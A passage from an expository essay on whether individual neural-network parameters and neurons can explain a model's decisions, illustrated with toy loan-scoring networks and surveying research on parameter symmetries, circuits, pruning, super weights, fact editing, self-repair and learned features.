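The test case for size is a Naive Bayes classifier of film reviews. One can explain its verdict on a short review by saying that these eight words outweigh those four, but no reader could take in the same kind of explanation with thousands of words on each side. Each weight would still be a simple statistic of the training data, so size does not cause training-opacity. Incrementality cannot cause inference-opacity, because randomly drawn starting weights could happen to match those of a trained network exactly, and the two networks would then be equally easy or hard to read.

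Sogaard describes a small decision tree that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. The tree is nonlinear but easy to follow. Two ReLU-like steps in a row are also manageable, as in a function that returns x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs from there to 30, and 12x + 19 for inputs above 30. Sogaard grants that a long sequence of such steps would be hard to follow, but attributes the difficulty to the sequence's size rather than its nonlinearity.

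This shows that nonlinearity is not enough by itself to cause opacity. It may still contribute in a large model, since the test adds one property at a time to a small one. Sogaard replies that some networks have no nonlinear activation functions, and that random forests can be large, instrumental and incremental, yet people often call them transparent. The forest example is unconvincing, because Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability. Sogaard also knows of no small inference-opaque model, but acknowledges having no proof that size is the only sufficient cause.

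### A million features, ten parameters and a million rules

Suppose a lender uses a linear model with a million named features, such as the amount of each payment on a customer's accounts. The execution record is long but complete, and each feature's contribution is exact, as in any linear model.

If debt supplies most of an applicant's refusal score, the lender can give debt as the reason. But suppose the score is 1.0 above the cut-off and no single contribution exceeds 0.001. Removing any 999 contributions would still leave the score above the cut-off, so a list that accounts for the refusal needs at least 1,000 entries. Each coefficient has a clear meaning, but no single one explains the decision. The lender can still add up all the terms for rent, or all those for gambling, and report the subtotals, because the features have names and the terms add. In a large nonlinear network, the subtotals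 may not add up to the output, so nonlinearity removes an easy way to deal with a model's size.

A small nonlinear network can keep all three senses of tracing. Let d be debt as a percentage of income, and let the refusal score be

0.01 × ReLU(d − 20) + 0.02 × ReLU(d − 40) − 0.03 × ReLU(d − 60)

This network has one input, three hidden neurons and ten parameters: three input weights of 1, three biases, three output weights and an output bias of 0. It works like an income tax with bands. The score is 0 up to a debt of 20%, rises by 0.01 per percentage point up to 40% and by 0.03 per point up to 60%, and then stays at 0.8. An applicant with debts of 50% scores 0.5. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.35, it can truthfully say that a debt of 45% would have been low enough. The refusal can even be traced to a single parameter, the bias of −40, which sets the debt above which the score rises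 faster. If it had been −50, the applicant would have scored 0.3 and been accepted.

Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, report that training two ReLU neurons on the XOR problem from random starting weights led to six different solutions. They fall into two families that compute different functions, although both answer the problem correctly. The lender's review network, for instance, counts the missed payments reported by two agencies and cancels the count if there are two. Another network could compute

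y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

with one neuron for reports from agency A alone and one for reports from agency B alone. The two networks agree whenever each report is 0 or 1. For reports of 0.7 and 0.6, however, the original gives 0.7 and the alternative gives 0.1. A person can read either network, but has to look inside to find out which one the lender is using.

With a million written rules, how easily a decision can be explained depends on how many rules fire. The engine can always record which ones did, and removing a rule and rerunning the case measures the difference it made. If two rules fire, the explanation is as short as in the lender's original two-rule system, but if 50,000 fire, it is too long for anyone to read. A decision tree with 2^20 endpoints, just over a million, can settle every case with 20 questions. Sogaard counts such a tree as opaque, which is fair for the model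 as a whole, since the definition concerns why it gives its outputs "in general". But the refused applicant only needs the 20 answers that applied. A decision by an ordinary deep network can't be reduced to a few steps in this way, because most of the network's weights enter into the calculation for every applicant.

### A deep network without nonlinearities

Without nonlinearities, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix, a table of weights with one row for each neuron. If W1 and W2 are the matrices of two layers and x is the list of features, the output is W2(W1x), which equals (W2W1)x. A lender could therefore replace any number of such layers with a single matrix. If the network outputs a single refusal score, this matrix has one coefficient per feature, and any biases combine into one constant.

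The execution record survives in this case. So do the contributions of the features, and reasons survive as well as they do in any linear model. The individual weights fare much worse. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain that for any invertible matrix A,

W2W1 = (W2A⁻¹)(AW1)

because A⁻¹ undoes A. Multiplying the first layer by A and the second by A⁻¹ changes the weights and the hidden activations but never the output. With 1,000 hidden neurons, A has a million entries, and almost any choice of them will do.

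A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the effect. Both versions below compute the refusal score as −0.5 × income + 6 × debt, where income is in tens of thousands and debt is a fraction of income. The applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 0.5.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 computes | income | income − 20 × debt |
| Hidden neuron 2 computes | debt | debt |
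| Output weight on neuron 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output weight on neuron 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Applicant's score | −2 + 3 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Both versions give every applicant the same score, and in both, hidden neuron 2 outputs the applicant's debt. Yet someone who read that neuron's output weight would conclude from version 1 that debt counts against applicants and from version 2 that it counts in their favour. Setting the weight to zero would not settle the matter, because this lowers the score from 1 to −2 in version 1 and raises it from 1 to 3 in version 2.

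The parameters of a network can thus lack a fixed meaning even without nonlinearity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks and found that two networks can compute the same function with dissimilar activations, or different functions with similar ones.

### Rescaling and reordering a ReLU network

Adding a ReLU after each hidden neuron removes most of this freedom. In version 2, the applicant's first hidden activation is 4 − 10 = −6. ReLU would turn it into 0, changing the score from 1 to −2. Version 1 would still give 1 because both of its activations are positive. In this respect, the nonlinearity ties the function more closely to particular neurons, which is the opposite of the popular explanation.

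A neuron's weights can still be rescaled without changing what it adds to the next sum. The neuron in the first loan example had a debt weight of 6 and an activation of 1.5. If its outgoing weight is 0.8, it adds 1.2 to the next sum. Multiplying both incoming weights and the bias by 10 raises the debt weight to 60 and the activation to 15. If the outgoing weight is also divided by 10, the neuron still adds 15 × 0.08 = 1.2. The same holds for every applicant, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z).

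Any positive factor works, so the debt weight could just as well be 60 or 0.006, and only its sign is fixed. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling fails for smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which do not grow in proportion to their input.

Reordering works with any of these functions. If two hidden neurons swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sum. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits, and the network gives the same outputs in all of them. "The weight from input 2 to hidden neuron 3" therefore doesn't identify a specific weight until we specify which of these equivalent networks we mean.

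According to Zhao and colleagues, under certain conditions the function a tanh network computes determines all its parameters except the order of the neurons and some signs. The parameters of a ReLU network can also change in other ways without changing the function, such as by lowering the bias of a neuron that never turns on. Zhao and colleagues report that experiments in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggest this extra freedom is less common in wide networks and more common in deep ones.

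The value of a parameter therefore depends both on the function the network computes and on which of many equivalent networks training happened to reach. For example, a debt weight of 6 means little without the outgoing weight of 0.8.

### Explanations that survive the changes

This is harmless if an explanation uses only quantities the changes don't affect. In the loan neuron, rescaling preserves the ratio between the debt and income weights and the product 6 × 0.8 along the path through the neuron. Removing the debt weight also has the same effect in both versions, cutting the neuron's contribution from 1.2 to 0.

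Rescaling changes the gradient. With a debt of 0.5, the gradient for the debt weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 before rescaling and 0.04 after. Ranking weights by gradient would therefore place this weight lower after rescaling, for no good reason. Multiplying each gradient by its weight solves the problem, since 0.4 × 6 and 0.04 × 60 are both 2.4.

A stricter version of this idea applies to methods that divide credit among input features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls it implementation invariance, which means that a method must divide the credit identically for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Gradients with respect to the features meet this requirement, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit back through the layers, do not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds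 that SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, also meets it.

Implementation invariance is a sensible requirement when an applicant asks which facts about them mattered, but it does not help explain single parameters, because equivalent networks need not have corresponding parameters. In the deep linear network, the coefficients that stay the same across equivalent networks are the entries of the product W2W1, and no stored weight has to equal any of them.

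Units larger than a single parameter are easier to interpret. An attention head is a part of a language model that determines which earlier words to draw on. It compares words using two weight matrices, which, like W1 and W2, can change together in ways that leave every comparison the same. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) calculates a number that these changes do not affect. It measures how much a head's comparisons can depend on the distance between words.

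Bento compared this number with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by copying whatever came next the first time. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlations were between −0.55 and −0.74, so heads that copied more tended to be less sensitive to distance. We can therefore learn something about a head's function from its weights, without running the model. But the number describes a whole head, and a low value does not guarantee that the head copies anything.

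Another approach is to agree on a standard version of each network. Researchers commonly compare networks with each other and with brains by looking at which inputs produce similar patterns of hidden activations. Theiss and colleagues show that two networks with exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity, and that extra neurons widen the range of possible patterns.

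They propose choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared parameters. For the loan neuron, this rule would change the debt weight of 6 and its single outgoing weight of 0.8 to about 2.2 each. Under certain conditions, which all six XOR solutions meet, the rule leaves only one pattern of similarities, in which features count according to their importance to the function. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer. Training does not generally end at the smallest version, so someone would have to convert the network first.

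### One network, many explanations

Even when the weights are fixed, several explanations of the same network can fit equally well. Many researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that accounts for some behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify only one circuit.

In one study, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the XOR problem. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, and they found 85 that solved the problem perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. They also started from two possible algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to locate them in the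 network so that altering a step of the algorithm had the same effect as altering the matching neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These are toy networks, and a circuit that works alone may not be what the full network relies on. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar results in GPT-2, a small language model. The task was to finish sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time, and each used about 4% of the model's connections. The two circuits shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections found in either.

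When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. This complicates the circuits' apparent resemblance to the arsonists, who could each have burned down the forest alone. How a circuit performs in isolation is evidently not a reliable guide to what it does in the whole model. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is "one valid realisation among many" and can still be informative.

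Different circuits can amount to the same explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for the task of copying a repeated sequence, varying how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but each generally worked for the other's words too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same method detected the difference.

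The shared core seems to conflict with the nearly separate circuits in GPT-2. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for alternatives, while Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search. The models and tasks also differed.

The results also depend on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five language models. Circuits made of large components were consistent for a given task, but largely the same components appeared in circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent.

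In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested whether separate sets of neurons within a small group could each change a model's answer. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the final one. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and, in 17 of the 28 cases, found two that shared no neurons and could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident, but Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

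Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make identical predictions, and this causes no problems. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence normally identifies a class of explanations that researchers cannot tell apart with the available tests, and that researchers should say which class they mean.

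The differences within such a class are often irrelevant to a refused applicant. If two circuits both imply that a debt of 34% would have been accepted, it makes no difference to the applicant which one the lender cites. If one implies that the debt was decisive and the other that the postcode was, the lender can test them by changing each fact in turn and rerunning the model. Two explanations that predict the same result for every such change may still identify different neurons as responsible, which matters to an engineer who wants to repair the network by editing neurons.

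## What happens when single parameters are removed or edited

Engineers have deleted weights from neural networks since the late 1980s, mainly to make the networks smaller and faster. Experiments with this technique, called pruning, also show how much individual parameters matter in real models.

### Pruning

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), pruned a network that read handwritten postcodes. They wanted to delete the weights whose removal would increase the error least. Removing each of the 2,578 parameters in turn and measuring the error again would have been too laborious, so they estimated the effects. At the end of training, the gradient is close to zero, so a tiny change to a weight makes almost no difference. The effect of a larger change depends on the curvature h, which measures how quickly the slope steepens as the weight moves. Setting a weight u to zero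 increases the error by roughly

h × u² / 2

For example, removing a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.08 adds 0.01 to the error. Removing a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.001 adds only 0.002, although the weight is four times as large.

Le Cun and colleagues predicted the effect of deleting many weights by adding up their estimates for each one. This worked well for up to about 800 weights, or 30% of the network. Beyond that, the error grew faster than predicted, partly because the effect of removing one weight depends on which others are gone. So even in a nonlinear network, the effects of single parameters can nearly add up if not too many change at once. When they retrained the remaining weights, they could delete about 1,500, or 60%, with almost no loss of performance. Deleting weights at random was too much worse to plot on the same chart.

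Han, Pool and colleagues applied a similar procedure to much larger networks in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015). They removed the smallest weights, retrained the rest and repeated the process. This cut AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million without reducing its accuracy.

Language models can also lose many weights with little damage. Researchers often measure the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely word fragments. In the tests in *AutoAssumption* (2026), good pruning methods could remove 10% of the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B, or about 650 million, and leave its perplexity almost unchanged at about 5.7. Removing half the weights without retraining, starting with the smallest, lowered the model's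 average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.4% to 48.2%. Accuracy fell only to 55.2% when the weights were chosen by a method called Wanda, which also considers the size of the inputs that each weight multiplies.

Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, removed weights from the similar LLaMA-2-7B in stages, adjusting some of the remaining weights after each stage:

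| Weights removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 60.2% |
| 50% | 7.0 | 55.3% |
| 70% | 11.0 | 49.2% |
| 80% | 14.2 | 44.5% |
| 90% | 21.0 | 38.8% |

Guessing would score about 36% on these tasks, so little of the model's ability remains with 90% of the weights removed. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, retrained the same model differently and reached a perplexity of 11.6 with 90% of the weights removed and 19.7 with 99% removed. They describe this as strong performance, which seems generous for the 99% version, since the model in the table scored little better than guessing when its perplexity was 21.

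Most single weights in these models can therefore be removed without any noticeable effect. If a lender's network refuses an applicant, removing any one weight would usually not change the refusal, so most weights fail even the "but for" test. Averages hide exceptions. If the refusal score is only 0.0001 above the cut-off, a weight with a tiny effect can decide the outcome. Pruning also does not show that the deleted weights had no effect. Half of them together clearly matter, and the remaining weights may have compensated for their removal during retraining.

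### The super weight

A few weights are exceptions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting just one of LLaMA-7B's nearly seven billion parameters to zero reduced its text to gibberish. They called this parameter a super weight.

Yu and colleagues found the weight by looking for extreme activations. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, followed by a matrix of weights that combines their activations into the block's output. The researchers ran the model on one prompt and looked for a matrix in which one input and one output were both far larger than the rest. They removed the single weight connecting that input to that output, then repeated the search until the largest activations had shrunk.

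They then tested LLaMA-7B on seven tasks, some of them different from those in the pruning studies:

| Version of LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Removing the super weight cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0.5% on a task that requires predicting the last word of a passage. The model still answered 39.6% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing, so Yu and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that the removal reduces the model to guessing. Still, removing this one weight does far more damage than removing 650 million well-chosen others.

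Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models with about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Each model has between one and six. In the models they checked, further training to follow instructions did not change the positions of the super weights.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models. Removing one weight from Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy on the easy science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024 but lowered its accuracy only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can evidently lose the ability to write and still often rank the right answer above three others.

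Subramanian and colleagues also removed the two largest weights from each of five newer models and found no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but this test is weak because super weights are not necessarily the largest weights. They did not search these five models for extreme activations, the method Yu and colleagues had used.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each word fragment to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to these models. Wesel (2025), in the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for single crucial weights in four mixture-of-experts models. Removing three weights from Qwen3-MoE made its answers incoherent, and all three were in experts that the earlier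 paper had identified. The other three models still wrote coherently without their candidate weights. The test was small, and Wesel suggests that another search method might find crucial weights elsewhere in those models.

### Necessary for every output

The super weight passes the "but for" test for nearly everything LLaMA-7B writes. If a lender used the model to write decision letters, removing the weight would turn both refusals and approvals into gibberish, so the weight cannot explain why one applicant was refused. Similarly, fire investigators name the match as the cause rather than the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed both. The 40% debt threshold in the lender's written rule is more like the match, because changing it alters the decision for some applicants and not others.

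The super weight produces a huge activation that, according to Yu and colleagues, has the same size and position whatever the prompt. Each block adds its output to a running list of numbers for each word fragment, so the huge value stays available to later blocks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced such values through several models. One or two early blocks add them, and a few late blocks cancel them out. In between, the model rescales the list before each block, so a list with a few huge values reaches the block as nearly the same input every time. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the huge activations as "implicit parameters" of the model.

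The location of these huge activations seems to be an accident of training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of the small model Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. The three positions with the largest activations were completely different in each version, but within a version they stayed the same across ten unrelated texts. Sun and colleagues also found that changing how a model rescales its activations can prevent the huge values without making it worse at predicting text. A model therefore doesn't need them to predict text, even if removing them from an existing model breaks it.

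The super weight has one describable effect, which is to make some common tokens less likely. Without it, LLaMA-7B becomes about twice as likely to produce "the", five times as likely to produce a full stop and ten times as likely to produce a comma. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model produces "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

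This is the closest that any single weight comes to refuting the thesis. The super weight partly explains why the model wrote "cold" rather than "the", but not why it wrote "cold" rather than "warm". The evidence shows only that super weights make meaningful words more likely in general, although *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of the research, suggests that they help determine which meaningful words a model produces. How they do this is also only partly understood. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored its huge activation, average accuracy rose only to 50.1%, regaining less than half of what the model had lost.

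### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Activations differ from one input to the next, so they are more promising than parameters for explaining a particular output. Meng, Bau and colleagues used them in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to look for the place where a language model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations. The model answers "Seattle".
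2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model now usually fails to give the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations for one word fragment at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again, those activations carry information that the answer depends on.

The method leaves every parameter unchanged. Meng and colleagues applied it to about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations for the last fragment of the subject's name at a middle layer recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests suggested that the blocks of neurons in the middle layers retrieve the fact, rather than the attention heads there.

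Meng and colleagues then edited a weight matrix in one of those blocks. After one edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the prompt. Changing this one fact added a small amount to nearly all of the matrix's 10 million weights. The method calculates these changes together, and no single weight stands for "Rome".

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found almost no correlation between how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit to that layer replaced the fact. They tested many facts and layers, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little, so a successful edit is not good evidence that tracing had found where the fact was stored. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or making the model recall it despite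 the noise. Tracing results helped predict success for only one kind, and even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

Causal tracing may still find the right place, because changing an output is a different task from finding what normally produces it. In the nine-parameter review network, for example, changing any of four parameters can send an application with two missed payments to review, although the four have different functions. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) make this argument more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They found that the best possible edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as retraining the whole model.

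Knowing how a model retrieves a fact may still help researchers edit that fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited the components that seemed to look up facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. These edits held up better than edits to components selected by other methods when the question changed form, and they were harder to undo with more training. So whether localisation helps with editing seems to depend on how researchers locate the components and what they want from the edit.

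Super weights are also important but poor targets for changes. Subramanian and colleagues tried to raise OLMo-1B's accuracy on the science questions from 60.7% by training only a small set of weights and freezing the rest. When they trained between 100 and 8,192 of the highest-ranked weights, accuracy fell to about 25%. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once.

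### Self-repair

Removing a part can also make it look less important than it was. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified three attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name into the answer during a name-completion task. When they removed all three, the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names shrank by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, were now copying the name instead.

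*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation between whole layers. When one attention layer was removed from a 7-billion-parameter model, a later one often contributed more. This happened even though the model had not been trained with random parts switched off, a method sometimes used that would encourage such compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several models and tested them on ordinary text. The models often compensated for the missing head, but usually only in part, and the amount varied greatly from one prompt to the next. Sometimes they overcompensated. Part of this repair, up to about 30% of a head's direct effect, came from the rescaling that a model applies before producing its output.

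Rescaling divides a list of activations by its overall size. Suppose the list is (3, 4), which has a size of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the first number supports the right answer. After rescaling, that number is 0.6. If a head contributed 2 of the 3, removing the head leaves (1, 4). Dividing by the old size would reduce the first number to 0.2, but the new size is about 4.12, so the number falls only to 0.24. Rescaling therefore offsets about a tenth of the drop without any backup component.

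The change after a removal therefore measures only what the rest of the model cannot replace, which can be much less than the part contributed when it was present. If a head adds 2 points to an answer's score and later layers make up 1.5 after its removal, the score falls by only 0.5. That figure correctly measures the effect of the removal, but it understates how much the head contributed to the intact model's answer. The same problem probably affects single weights, since a model that can compensate for a missing head can presumably compensate for one of the thousands of weights inside it. The super weight is unusual because the rest of the model cannot make up for its loss.

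### A microprocessor with known wiring

Removal experiments on a neural network are hard to interpret when nobody knows the correct explanation of how it works. Jonas and Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by simulating the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know what each of its 3,510 transistors does and how they combine to perform calculations.

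Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected one or two games. A transistor needed for only one game belongs to a circuit for a basic operation, such as adding two numbers, that the other games could start without. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

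The experiment shows that naming a part after whatever fails without it can be misleading. Jonas and Kording also tried several other methods from neuroscience, such as looking for correlations between transistors, but none revealed how the chip processes information.

A processor running three games is a poor model of a trained network. The chip's designers had little reason to include redundant parts, while many networks work well with half their weights removed. The experiment was also crude, because each game combines many operations and the test recorded only whether the game started, not any other change in behaviour. An investigator who could choose the programs would run one that only adds and another that only compares numbers, and would soon notice which transistors mattered for each. Researchers studying a neural network can likewise choose what to test it on.

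Better tests might well have led Jonas and Kording to the circuit that adds, but they would not have found a single transistor that adds, because addition takes many transistors working together. To recognise the circuit, an investigator would have to treat those transistors as a unit and compare its output with the sum of its inputs.

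## Whether single neurons can be read

The next unit up from a single parameter is the neuron, which in a language model combines thousands of weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in several of the studies below, keeps a running list of 4,096 numbers for each word fragment. Each of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons has 12,288 weights: two sets of 4,096 that determine when and how strongly the neuron is active, and a third set of 4,096 that determines what it adds to the list. If people could say what each neuron does, they might be able to explain a decision in terms of neurons, even if they could not explain any of the weights.

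Most current language models use gated neurons, which differ slightly from the ReLU neurons in the loan examples. A gated neuron calculates two weighted sums of the running list, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in two directions. Researchers call these its poles and often explain them separately.

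### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The superposition hypothesis, that networks overlap concepts to fit in more of them than they have neurons, would explain why such neurons exist. Suppose a lender's network has two neurons for three concepts, and represents each concept by a pair of activations:

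| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New job | 1 | 0 |
| Several new loans | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Missed payment | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by that concept's numbers, adds the products and applies ReLU. If a missed payment is the only concept that applies to the applicant, the sums are 1 for the missed payment and −0.5 for each of the other two. ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so all three results are exactly right.

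The method begins to fail when concepts occur together. For an applicant with a new job and several new loans, the activations add up to 0.5 on neuron 1 and 0.87 on neuron 2, and both concepts register at only half strength. If the applicant has also missed a payment, the activations cancel out and none of the three concepts registers. Overlapping therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to read, since an activation of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean new loans or a missed payment.

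People often confuse polysemanticity with superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when they observe it responding to more than one concept. Superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, is one possible cause, because some neurons must then respond to several concepts. But a neuron could also do so for other reasons, and much of the recent dispute is about how often that happens.

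### The turn to learned features

In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons that detect dogs. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. In 2022, Olah and other researchers trained small ReLU networks on artificial data and showed that this sharing of neurons between concepts, called superposition, can occur when each concept is rare.

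Two results from 2023 suggested that neurons in language models were mostly unreadable. In a study by Anthropic researchers, a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model for readability on a scale of 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which, Cammarata explains, meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of those neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that captured more than half of the variation in their activations.

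Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* calls unreadable neurons "a serious roadblock" and proposes decomposing groups of neurons into features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of mostly zeros and can approximately rebuild the originals from it. Each entry in the list is a learned feature. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn the activations (−0.5, −0.87) into (0, 0, 1), with one entry for each concept. A related tool, the transcoder, uses such features to imitate what a whole block of neurons does to its input.

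Learned features have their own problems. The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, so part of the original computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept can split into several features, and a feature can fail to respond to some examples of the concept it seems to represent. An explanation in terms of learned features also describes the second network, so researchers have to check that it is true of the original network.

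### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned features were needed to find small circuits. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how much higher it scored the right verb form, "are", than the wrong one, "is". They estimated each neuron's influence on this gap, kept the most influential neurons as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. They considered the circuit faithful if the gap remained. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their average activations to see whether the gap disappeared.

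About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, so neuron circuits were as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. For each sentence pattern, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 others to test it, so they did not fit the circuits to the test sentences.

Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they used the numbers that a block of neurons adds to the running list, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Using the activations of the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this works because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This fits the earlier observation that adding ReLU to a deep linear network removes most of the freedom to mix its hidden neurons.

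The remaining improvement came from RelP, a more accurate way of estimating influence. It freezes each nonlinear step at its value for the current input, which makes the calculation linear, and then works backward through the layers to estimate each neuron's influence. Arora and colleagues used this simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

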